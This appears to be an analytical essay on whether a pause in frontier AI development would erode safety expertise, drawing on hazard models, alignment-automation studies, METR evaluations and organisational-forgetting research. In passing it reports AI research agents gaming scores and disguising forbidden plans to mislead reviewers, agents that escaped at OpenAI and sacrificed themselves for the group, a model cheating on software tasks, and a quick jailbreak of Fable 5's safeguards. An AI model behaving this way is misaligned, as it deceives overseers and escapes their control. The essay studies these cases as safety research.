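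A law that required a company team to assess every new model and an outside team to test it would probably increase the demand for safety expertise. The government would also need people who could judge both teams' work. All these employers would be hiring from the same small pool. Specialists would have little reason to leave the field, but testing might pull many of them away from research.

Amodei also gives a reason to think that caution attracts staff. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Rivals became much more interested in a practice once a few recruits had told them about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that some candidates name such practices to get the job. Anthropic was growing fast when it hired these people, so their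 decisions don't show that anyone would join or stay at a company that had stopped growing.

The plan may gain less time than Amodei wants. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company continued it. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

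Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume only if the talks failed. On these estimates, Amodei's waiting period would preserve every safety job but give the people in them only a few more months.

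### Room for research and for a next step

If a restriction lasts for years, its designers have to decide what researchers may do in the meantime. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) separates three tasks: halting further progress ("red-lighting"), continuing alignment research during the slowdown ("safety progress"), and approving further steps in capability once they are safe enough ("green-lighting"). Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

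A pure halt needs only red-lighting. Carlsmith accepts that a halt might be worthwhile if the danger were extreme, but doubts that it could last for decades, because AI methods keep improving. At roughly the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If a halt can last only a few years, researchers have to use that time well, so Carlsmith regards alignment research on real AI systems as the main purpose of restraint.

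Carlsmith would rather restrict AI in stages than impose a single pause. Developers could move to each new level of capability only after showing that the step was safe. This has advantages for the workforce over an open-ended halt. Evaluators would judge real applications to proceed throughout, instead of waiting years for one, and students could expect to work on stronger models eventually.

But a staged system needs judges whom everyone trusts. Within one country, a regulator could employ neutral experts to examine a company's safety case (its documented argument that a system is safe), much as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building them. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the examiners would see each side's most valuable secrets, and each government would suspect the other's nationals of passing them on. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle.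 This distrust would also split the supply of experts, since a specialist whom Washington trusted to read American safety cases might be unacceptable to Beijing.

The outcome also depends on what governments want the time for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would use it to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects many versions of that plan to take more than a decade, and today's alignment researchers would have little to do during that time. Carlsmith also disagrees with campaigners who think safety specialists should give up technical work to promote restraint. If many specialists took that advice, the field would lose technical skill before any halt began.

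Carlsmith offers a rough test of how long to delay. Delay also does harm, because people die of causes that advanced AI might prevent and civilisation stays exposed to other disasters. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at 0.1 per cent a year. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would easily meet this test. But a halt that drove out the people who reduce the risk could fail it, however well governments enforced the halt.

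### When to pause, and for how long

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten account of the 2023 debate in which Belrose took part, sorts the proposals by design. Nobody in the debate defended the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might change nothing.

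A "surgical pause" is meant to make a pause of a given length more useful by timing it well. It should begin just before AI becomes dangerous, so that alignment researchers have the most advanced models to work with, and end just before a less careful rival catches up. If China were two years behind, Alexander would have the pause last just under two years. The leading company could do this alone by using its lead to work on safety, though help from other companies and governments could give it more time.

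One advantage of this timing is that safety researchers would enter the pause fresh from working on the strongest models and leave it before their skills had much time to fade. But Alexander concedes that people might not know when AI was about to become dangerous, or how large the lead was. Recognising that moment would take evaluators with recent experience of frontier models, so the field would already have to be strong when the pause began. Employers also couldn't hire for a pause without knowing when it would start.

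Bad drafting could undermine even a well-timed restriction. *We're not ready* warns of rules with so many loopholes that they amount to an honour system. People who worry about AI risk might then stay out of AI development entirely, while those who worry less raced ahead. This is one of the few passages in the debate that directly addresses who would keep working on AI development. The cautious researchers might keep all their skills, but they would no longer work where people were building dangerous systems.

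Alexander also quotes Belrose's prediction that safety researchers would need government approval for work that might advance capabilities, which would slow them the way drug regulation slows medicine.

### Who runs the pause

Another argument is that the management of a pause matters more than its length. It assumes that AI systems will do most of the safety research, so the speed of the work will depend on which systems people trust to do it and how well they understand the results. Good management might then speed up safety research more than tenfold, while making a pause ten times longer would take an immense political effort. On this view, a one-year pause run by an experienced safety researcher would be better than a three-year pause run by a typical head of an AI company.

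Suppose a manager can choose between two AI systems. One speeds up research tenfold and carries a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster per year of use. The other speeds it up fortyfold but carries a 5 per cent chance per year. Forty years' worth of research would take one year with the stronger system, at a 5 per cent risk, or four years with the weaker one, at a total risk of about 0.8 per cent. On these numbers, the length of the restriction matters more than the argument implies, because only a manager with four years could choose the safer system.

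Critics reply that AI may become dangerous before it speeds up research much. Some also expect a pause of fixed length to end in disaster because nobody will have solved alignment in time, so a three-year pause would be worth three times as much as a one-year pause. The argument would also fail if nobody could check an AI's work well enough, because people would then have to do the safety research themselves. But if the argument is right, the most important people to keep during a restriction are the few who can tell whether an AI's research is sound. Losing a few dozen of them could do more harm than losing hundreds of junior researchers.

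### A model of what a pause buys

How much the design of a restriction matters depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which starts at zero. Each month it grows according to this formula:

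growth in S = yield × learning multiplier

The yield is what a month of research adds when safety research gets its usual share of the computing power, which Gan sets at 5 per cent. The multiplier adjusts for a larger or smaller share:

learning multiplier = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The multiplier on learning is 1 when safety research gets its usual share of computing power. It is still 0.5 when safety research gets none, because Gan assumes the company keeps learning in other ways, such as by studying the models it has already released. Returns diminish as the share rises, so giving safety research all the computing power, twenty times the usual amount, raises the multiplier to only 2.74.

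The hazard is the chance per month that catastrophe strikes, given that it hasn't yet. Knowledge reduces it:

hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

When S is zero, the hazard is unchanged. It halves when S reaches 0.69, and halves again with each further 0.69. Part of the hazard comes from running a model of a given capability, and part from moving up to a stronger one. A pause removes the second part while it lasts, but the first part remains because the company is still running its existing model.

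Nobody has measured the yield, so Gan inferred it from judgements in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. These judgements concern the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the project expects this period to last 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. It expects that chance to fall to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated this regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the period and calculated the yield that would produce the same fall. The result was 0.0861 a month, which means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

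During a 12-month pause at the usual safety share, S grows by 12 × 0.0861 × 1, or 1.03. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, every later hazard is 36 per cent of what it would have been. The table uses Gan's formulas to repeat the calculation for other ways of using the computing power. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe over the whole period if the company then resumes at its old pace. Without a pause, that chance would be 75 per cent.

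| Use of computing power during the pause | Safety share | Learning multiplier | Growth in S | Later hazard multiplied by | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goes to customers | 0% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 5% | 1 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 40% |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 55% | 2.16 | 2.23 | 0.11 | 15% |
| All goes to safety research | 100% | 2.74 | 2.83 | 0.06 | 9% |

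Across four pauses of the same length, the chance of catastrophe ranges from 9 to 57 per cent. Gan chose the yield to produce the 40 per cent figure, so that figure is not a finding, and the other results depend on the same choice. Gan describes the magnitudes as judgements rather than estimates, and cites others who put the danger much lower: one group of forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Starting from a lower figure would shrink every number in the last column but leave their order unchanged.

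### Pausing early or late

Gan also tests the idea behind the surgical pause, that a pause helps more once models have improved. Safety research might be more productive by then, and its findings would have less time to go out of date before the most dangerous models arrived. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which computing power moves from capability research to safety research. The falls are in percentage points, from a starting chance of 75 per cent.

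| Yield by the end of the period | Knowledge retained | Best month to start | Fall from an immediate pause | Fall from the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

"Retained" here means that knowledge gained from early models still applies to later ones, regardless of how many staff stay. If all the knowledge carries over, an immediate pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60.2 percentage points, to about 15 per cent. If half carries over, the pause cuts it by 44.4 points.

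Waiting helps noticeably only if the yield triples and half the early knowledge is lost, and even then it gains just 3.1 points. Waiting too long does far more harm. Three-quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three of the 18 months. If the yield stays constant and all knowledge carries over, a pause that starts after month 16.7 increases the risk, because the company spends extra time running an already dangerous model and has little future danger left to reduce. On these numbers, anyone unsure when to start a surgical pause would do better to start too early than too late.

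### Adding people to the model

In Gan's model, computing power turns directly into knowledge, without accounting for the people needed to use it. Moving capability research's share of computing power to safety would immediately give safety teams eleven times their usual amount. A few hundred people could not design and interpret eleven times as many experiments without recruits from capability research or extensive help from AI. Even the multiplier of 0.5 for a company that uses no computing power for safety depends on someone still studying its AI models.

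One way to account for the workforce is to assume that losing staff lowers the yield. If a halt drove away enough people to halve the yield, a 12-month pause that moved computing power from capability research to safety would multiply later hazard by 0.33 instead of 0.11. A pause that kept the usual safety share and the full yield would multiply it by 0.36, so losing the staff would cancel almost all the benefit of moving the computing power.

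Gan's work on deadlines suggests a stricter limit. Suppose a government promises to keep the monthly hazard below about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies, and to delay AI by no more than a year so that a rival can't catch up. Without safety knowledge, the hazard of running the final model would be about 57 times the combined limit. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, researchers would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available to close that gap. If the yield of their research fell below 57 per cent of Gan's figure, 30 months would be too short and no rule could keep both promises. A restriction would cause this if it drove away enough people to halve the yield.

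If safety research achieves nothing, a slowdown can be worse than full speed, because the company spends longer running each dangerous model. One rule Gan tests reserves a quarter of the computing power for safety and leaves only 7.7 per cent for capability research. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

Gan counts the service that customers lose but not the company's lost income. One of the safest policies in the paper cuts the chance of catastrophe to 2 per cent at the fitted yield, but customers get no service for 30 months, and someone else would have to pay the safety teams during that time. Moving only capability research's share of the computing power to safety would be easier to finance, since customers would keep their usual 45 per cent.

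The model also leaves out forgetting during a pause. Knowledge loses value only when capability advances, so S would keep rising throughout a ten-year halt. If people left or got out of practice, some of the stock would disappear every month even if nobody was training a stronger model. With an illustrative loss of 5 per cent a month and the usual safety share, S would level off at 0.0861 ÷ 0.05, or 1.72, because the field would then be losing knowledge as fast as it gained it. Later hazard would never fall below about 18 per cent of its original level, however long the halt lasted.

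## Whether safety researchers need ever stronger models to keep their expertise

A halt would leave researchers with the models that existed when it began. Whether they could stay expert by studying those models depends on three claims that people often conflate: that safety work needs capable models at all, that it needs the newest ones, and that researchers lose skill when no newer ones arrive. Someone can accept the first claim and still think a five-year-old model would be enough. Belrose's warning that a pause would cut researchers off from useful feedback requires more than the first claim, because a halt would take away only future models.

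### Models from 2023 and models from 2026

Amodei compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, manipulation, cheating or hacking, so researchers who wanted to fix those faults had almost nothing to study. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

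If Amodei is right, a halt now would harm expertise less than a halt in 2023 would have. Researchers limited to models at the level of GPT-4 could not have studied agents like those that escaped at OpenAI in July. With today's models, researchers could rerun such an attack, changing one step of the training at a time to see whether the agents still cheated. Amodei opposes a halt and does not draw this conclusion himself.

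Amodei's comparison also raises a problem for supporters of a halt. Some people in 2023 thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of the time, but he now thinks they could learn very little. A researcher in 2029 might say the same about the models of 2026. Amodei expects that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and nobody can study such a group yet. However, he supports his view with an analogy and no measurements, and he runs a company that sells new models.

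### What small models can teach

Some safety work needs only small models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten faults in open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The faults included sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

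AI agents did the research. Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and received a score from three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the method had covered:

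gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that gave honest answers 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards would have closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results by multiplying them together and taking the root, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. This discouraged the agents from fixing only one narrow version of a fault.

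For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement persisted when the team applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The team also gave 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favored the agents, because the people got one attempt and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. But the agents did just as well without a human idea to start from.

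This kind of research could easily continue under a halt. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone train with as much computation as sixteen advanced chips can do in a week, roughly 5,000 times what one of these half-hour runs needs. Researchers would still need something like Opus 4.8 to do the work, but they could use a model that already existed when the halt began, unless governments restricted its use.

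The study also hints at how much of this expertise people can write down. Each agent began every attempt with no memory of earlier ones except a file of notes on what it had tried. When the team took away the survey of earlier research, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Stopping the agents from reading one another's results cut it from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. The team ran each comparison only once, so the exact sizes of these drops mean little, but written records seem to contain much of the knowledge needed to work on a known fault that has a good test.

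### Whether a fix carries over to a stronger model

Safety researchers under a halt would use weaker models to prepare for stronger ones, somewhat as weapons laboratories used simulation in place of nuclear tests. That works only if findings from the weaker models also hold for the stronger ones. Chen and colleagues checked their methods on larger models, but these were still far weaker than the frontier, so the checks provide little evidence about the next generation.

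One of their experiments came closer. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 the job of fixing all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

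So a weaker AI can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger one. But Sonnet 5 could test every attempt on the stronger model, and under a halt there would be no stronger model to test on. A more relevant experiment for a halt would finish a method on one generation of models and then apply it, unchanged, to the next two or three. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) uses the question of whether a technique will keep working on smarter models as an example of a problem that is hard to turn into a measurable task.

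Researchers also can't fix a fault they have never seen. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Their agents couldn't work on any of these failures because the agents needed a score to raise.

Some faults get worse from one model to the next, which makes them easier to anticipate. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and risks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks at a higher rate than any other model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A tester who had worked only with earlier models would at least have known to look for cheating. The July escape was harder to foresee. Amodei describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, which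 no test of a small model working alone could have shown.

The claim that safety work needs the newest models is much stronger for discovering faults than for fixing known ones. During a halt, researchers could keep working on the faults they already know about, but they couldn't discover those that appear only in stronger models.

### Whether AI systems could hold the expertise themselves

If a frozen model could do safety research well, society might keep much of the expertise through a long halt, even if many researchers retired or took other jobs. Chen and colleagues show that current models can handle research when they can measure their progress with a test, but choosing what to research is a different skill.

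Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured that skill. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the team kept only judgements in which they felt strongly confident. This left 92 pairs in which the researchers judged one proposal better than the other. A model takes the test by picking the better proposal in each pair.

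The team estimates that human researchers would agree with these labels about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, or on about 55 of 92 pairs, compared with 46 for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 10 percentage points either way, so the result barely separates it from guessing, but it is clearly below the human estimate.

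The test also treats the researchers' shared opinion as the right answer, though they could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) used published work as the standard instead. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that scientists in four fields published in 2026. The proposals covered the same topics as the papers but rarely took the same concrete approaches. When experts rated both without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on chance of success.

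METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task closer to the daily work of safety staff, and its employees judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI agents that do research also need supervision. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts their agents made. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a plan that the rules forbade. None of this affected the reported results. The team warns that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively could tamper with the scoring itself.

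During a halt, frozen models could probably preserve the skill of carrying out research on known problems. People would still have to choose the problems, invent the tests and notice when an AI's results looked too good. frmsaul hopes automation will free human researchers for this work. If the people who do it well left during a halt, today's models could not replace them.

### How a tester's knowledge goes out of date

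People who design evaluations have to keep replacing them. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that it needed longer tasks because most of those behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less.

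In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that were more open-ended. On METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months, which is eightfold in a year. At that rate, a tester who needs 30-hour tasks today would need 240-hour tasks, or six working weeks each, a year from now. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work for one person.

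Progress may also have sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets METR's study of Anthropic as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

A halt would help testers because they could spend two years building a test without stronger models making it obsolete. But they would lose practice at preparing for a model stronger than any they have tested, which METR's staff now get every few months. Nobody has measured how quickly that ability fades without practice, so the claim that skills decay when no newer models arrive is still a guess.

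Interpreting the evidence is also hard, even for people with full access to it. Evaluators saw confidential information inside Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The redactions covered most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can read its conclusions but can't practise interpreting much of the evidence behind them.

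Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That reason would be weaker if a halt bound every company and covert projects were not a serious threat. Such a halt could therefore spread expertise that only a few people have today, although no one seems to have proposed this.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest thing to a test of losing access to the newest models came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend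 access to Fable 5*.

Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a little earlier.

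At least one outside safety team had been making progress on jailbreaking Fable 5. The Stack quotes Xander Davies, who leads the team at Britain's AI Security Institute that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He and a colleague, Giorgi Giglemiani, had built a jailbreak within hours of getting access and spent two more days extending it. They believed they were well on the way to one that would work on almost any request. It is unclear whether the suspension interrupted them.

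There appears to be no public record of how the suspension affected outside safety researchers. Critics spoke mostly for people who defend computer systems. Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* illustrates what defenders stood to lose by reporting that Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, did complain to Axios, but about process, saying the government's approach felt "very ad hoc".

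Even a full record of the suspension would provide little evidence about whether researchers lose skills during a halt. Nineteen days is too short for anyone to forget much, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The suspension also removed existing models, which a halt need not do.

Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Researchers could have studied that danger on older models, but they needed Fable 5 itself to find the hole in its safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams. New models create safety work, so a company with nothing to launch might assign fewer people to it.

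Outside researchers had only partial access even while the models were running. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, and that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had also secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy after researchers accused it of sabotage.

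Researchers don't seem to need free use of the newest models to stay expert. Few outside the frontier developers have it, yet some are plainly experts, since Davies and Giglemiani needed only hours to get past Fable 5's safeguards. But those two had early experience with strong models, and a halt would test whether people could do the same after years without new ones.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

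AI companies could answer part of the question using models they already have. They could take safety methods that researchers developed on a model from early 2025, apply them unchanged to each later generation, and measure how much of the benefit remained. If most of it lasted for three generations, work on frozen models would be good preparation for stronger ones. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest training an AI to predict one generation's failures from what people knew about the previous one, and checking its predictions against past generations.

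Testing whether researchers lose their skills would require a trial with researchers. Suppose 60 experienced safety researchers, about a tenth of McAleese's count, agreed to take part. For a year, 30 chosen at random would work only with models that existed at the start and avoid reading about newer ones. The other 30 would work with each new model as it came out. Both groups would then look for faults that the organisers had hidden in three new models.

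That would give 90 examinations in each group. If researchers with up-to-date experience found the fault 70 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, the trial would detect the difference about four times in five. It would need more people if each researcher's three results tended to be similar. The organisers should also record how long the slower group took to catch up. A deficit that disappeared after three weeks with a new model would mean that researchers needed some retraining before a halt ended. One that lasted for a year would support Belrose's argument.

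A one-year trial would measure what is now only a guess, though it could not show what happens after ten years. It would have to take place before a halt, because afterwards there would be no newer models to test either group on.

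## How fast skills fade when production stops

Until someone directly tests how fast AI safety expertise fades, the closest measurements come from shipyards, aircraft factories and ambulance services. None of them involves AI, so applying their figures to safety research is an inference.

Economists call the loss organisational forgetting. A firm gains knowledge by doing a job repeatedly and loses it when it stops or slows down. The standard model follows the firm's stock of knowledge from month to month:

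knowledge this month = retention rate × knowledge last month + new experience

New experience usually means recent output, such as the number of ships or aircraft finished. At a retention rate of 0.95, the firm loses 5 per cent of its stock of experience each month and has to keep producing to replace what it loses. Economists can't observe the stock, so they infer it from the hours of labour each unit takes. If each ship takes fewer hours than the last, the yard is learning. If the hours rise after a quiet period, the yard may have forgotten something, but hours can also rise for other reasons.

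### Two readings of the Liberty ships

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* credits this model to Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, who applied it in 1990 to the Liberty ships, cheap cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that quotes a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, reports that they found a knowledge loss of about 15 to 25 per cent a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped production for a year would keep 3 to 14 per cent of its knowledge.

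Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives and found rates of forgetting that were far smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". The records let Thompson account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more hours to build it, and those extra hours look like forgetting in a model that leaves out the switch.

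Thompson's earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), had already raised doubts about how much the yards learned. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose impressively, but capital equipment also increased and the ships became more likely to develop dangerous fractures. An economist who counted the whole rise as learning would overestimate how much knowledge the yards had to begin with.

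Hidalgo's book puts Thompson's later estimate at 3 to 6 per cent a month, which is hard to reconcile with "may well be zero". Either value is a small fraction of the original figure. The table shows how much the differences matter if a firm produces nothing.

| Monthly retention rate | Left after 6 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 18% | 3% | almost nothing | Liberty ships, fastest 1990 figure |
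| 0.85 | 38% | 14% | almost nothing | Liberty ships, slowest 1990 figure |
| 0.94 | 69% | 48% | 2% | Thompson, upper figure in Hidalgo's book |
| 0.95 | 74% | 54% | 5% | Illustration |
| 0.96 | 78% | 61% | 9% | Benkard, on the Lockheed L-1011 |
| 0.97 | 83% | 69% | 16% | Thompson, lower figure in Hidalgo's book |
| 0.99 | 94% | 89% | 55% | Illustration |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Thompson, if forgetting is zero |

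Excluding the 1990 figures, a six-month stop leaves at least two-thirds of the knowledge. The effect of a five-year stop is much harder to judge, because rates that look almost the same over six months leave anywhere from 2% of the knowledge to all of it after five years.

### The airliner that got harder to build

Lockheed built the L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner, between 1970 and 1984. It sold badly, and output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. Those swings make it useful for measuring forgetting. When a factory produces at a steady pace, as many military ones do, fast learning with some forgetting looks much like slower learning with none.

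Benkard had Lockheed's labour records for nearly every aircraft. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Later aircraft took more, with a peak at the 181st in March 1980, whereas hours should have kept falling if experience only accumulated. A model with learning but no forgetting left about 45 per cent of the variation in labour unexplained, and adding forgetting cut that to about 9 per cent.

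The estimated retention rate was 0.96 a month. Benkard also estimated how labour depends on knowledge:

hours per aircraft ∝ knowledge^(−0.63)

After a year without production, Lockheed would have had 61 per cent of its knowledge left. An aircraft would then have taken about 36 per cent more hours to build than before the stop (0.61^(−0.63) ≈ 1.36), but still far fewer than if Lockheed had been starting again.

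Lockheed also lost experience when it changed the product. In 1978 it introduced a shorter version of the aircraft, built by the same workers in the same plants, and Benkard estimates that only about 70 per cent of the experience carried over. The first shorter aircraft needed about 25 per cent more labour than the older version would have. If Lockheed had stopped for a year and then restarted with the new version, it would have lost experience from both the pause and the change, and the first aircraft would have taken about 70 per cent more hours. Safety researchers would face the same two losses at the end of a halt. No one knows whether the share of experience that carries over between two generations of AI is higher or lower than 70 per cent.

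### What else could have raised the hours

Critics think Benkard's model attributes the effects of other problems to forgetting. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that simpler explanations do at least as well. Two of them had worked as economists at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, where they analysed the costs of its MD-80 airliner.

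*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes how researchers added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to a model of aircraft production costs. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may ask the factory to take a part from an unfinished plane to get an old one flying again. With these factors included, the model matched the MD-80's costs closely while assuming little forgetting. Forgetting also explained less of the L-1011's costs, although the researchers had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute.

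They also looked at strikes at both companies and found that costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. *Do Industrial Relations Affect Plant Performance?* (Kleiner, Leonard and Pilarski, 2002), an earlier study of an aircraft maker, similarly found that production recovered within one to four months of strikes and slowdowns.

But a strike is a poor test of what happens when a firm shrinks. Supervisors keep the line going during the strike and the strikers come back afterward, so the firm keeps most of its knowledge. Lockheed, by contrast, laid people off during its slump. Under its union contract, senior workers who lost their posts could take the jobs of junior ones, who could then displace others. When work picked up, filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Benkard points out that a firm can lose knowledge this way even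 if no individual worker forgets anything.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Some of the extra hours at Lockheed were probably due to missing parts, so the 0.96 estimate may be too pessimistic. The rest of the extra hours may depend less on how long production stopped than on whether the same people came back to the same jobs.

### Losing people and losing practice

Ambulance records show which paramedic treated which patient, so researchers can separate the skill paramedics lose through lack of practice from the experience a company loses when paramedics leave. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, did this using ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. They found that turnover caused about twice as much knowledge loss as lack of practice did.

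Suppose, for illustration, that after some time a paramedic who stays with a company retains 90 per cent of the value of past experience. For a paramedic who left, the company still benefits from 70 per cent, through habits and advice that colleagues picked up. Skill decay then accounts for 10 percentage points of the loss, and the departure for another 20.

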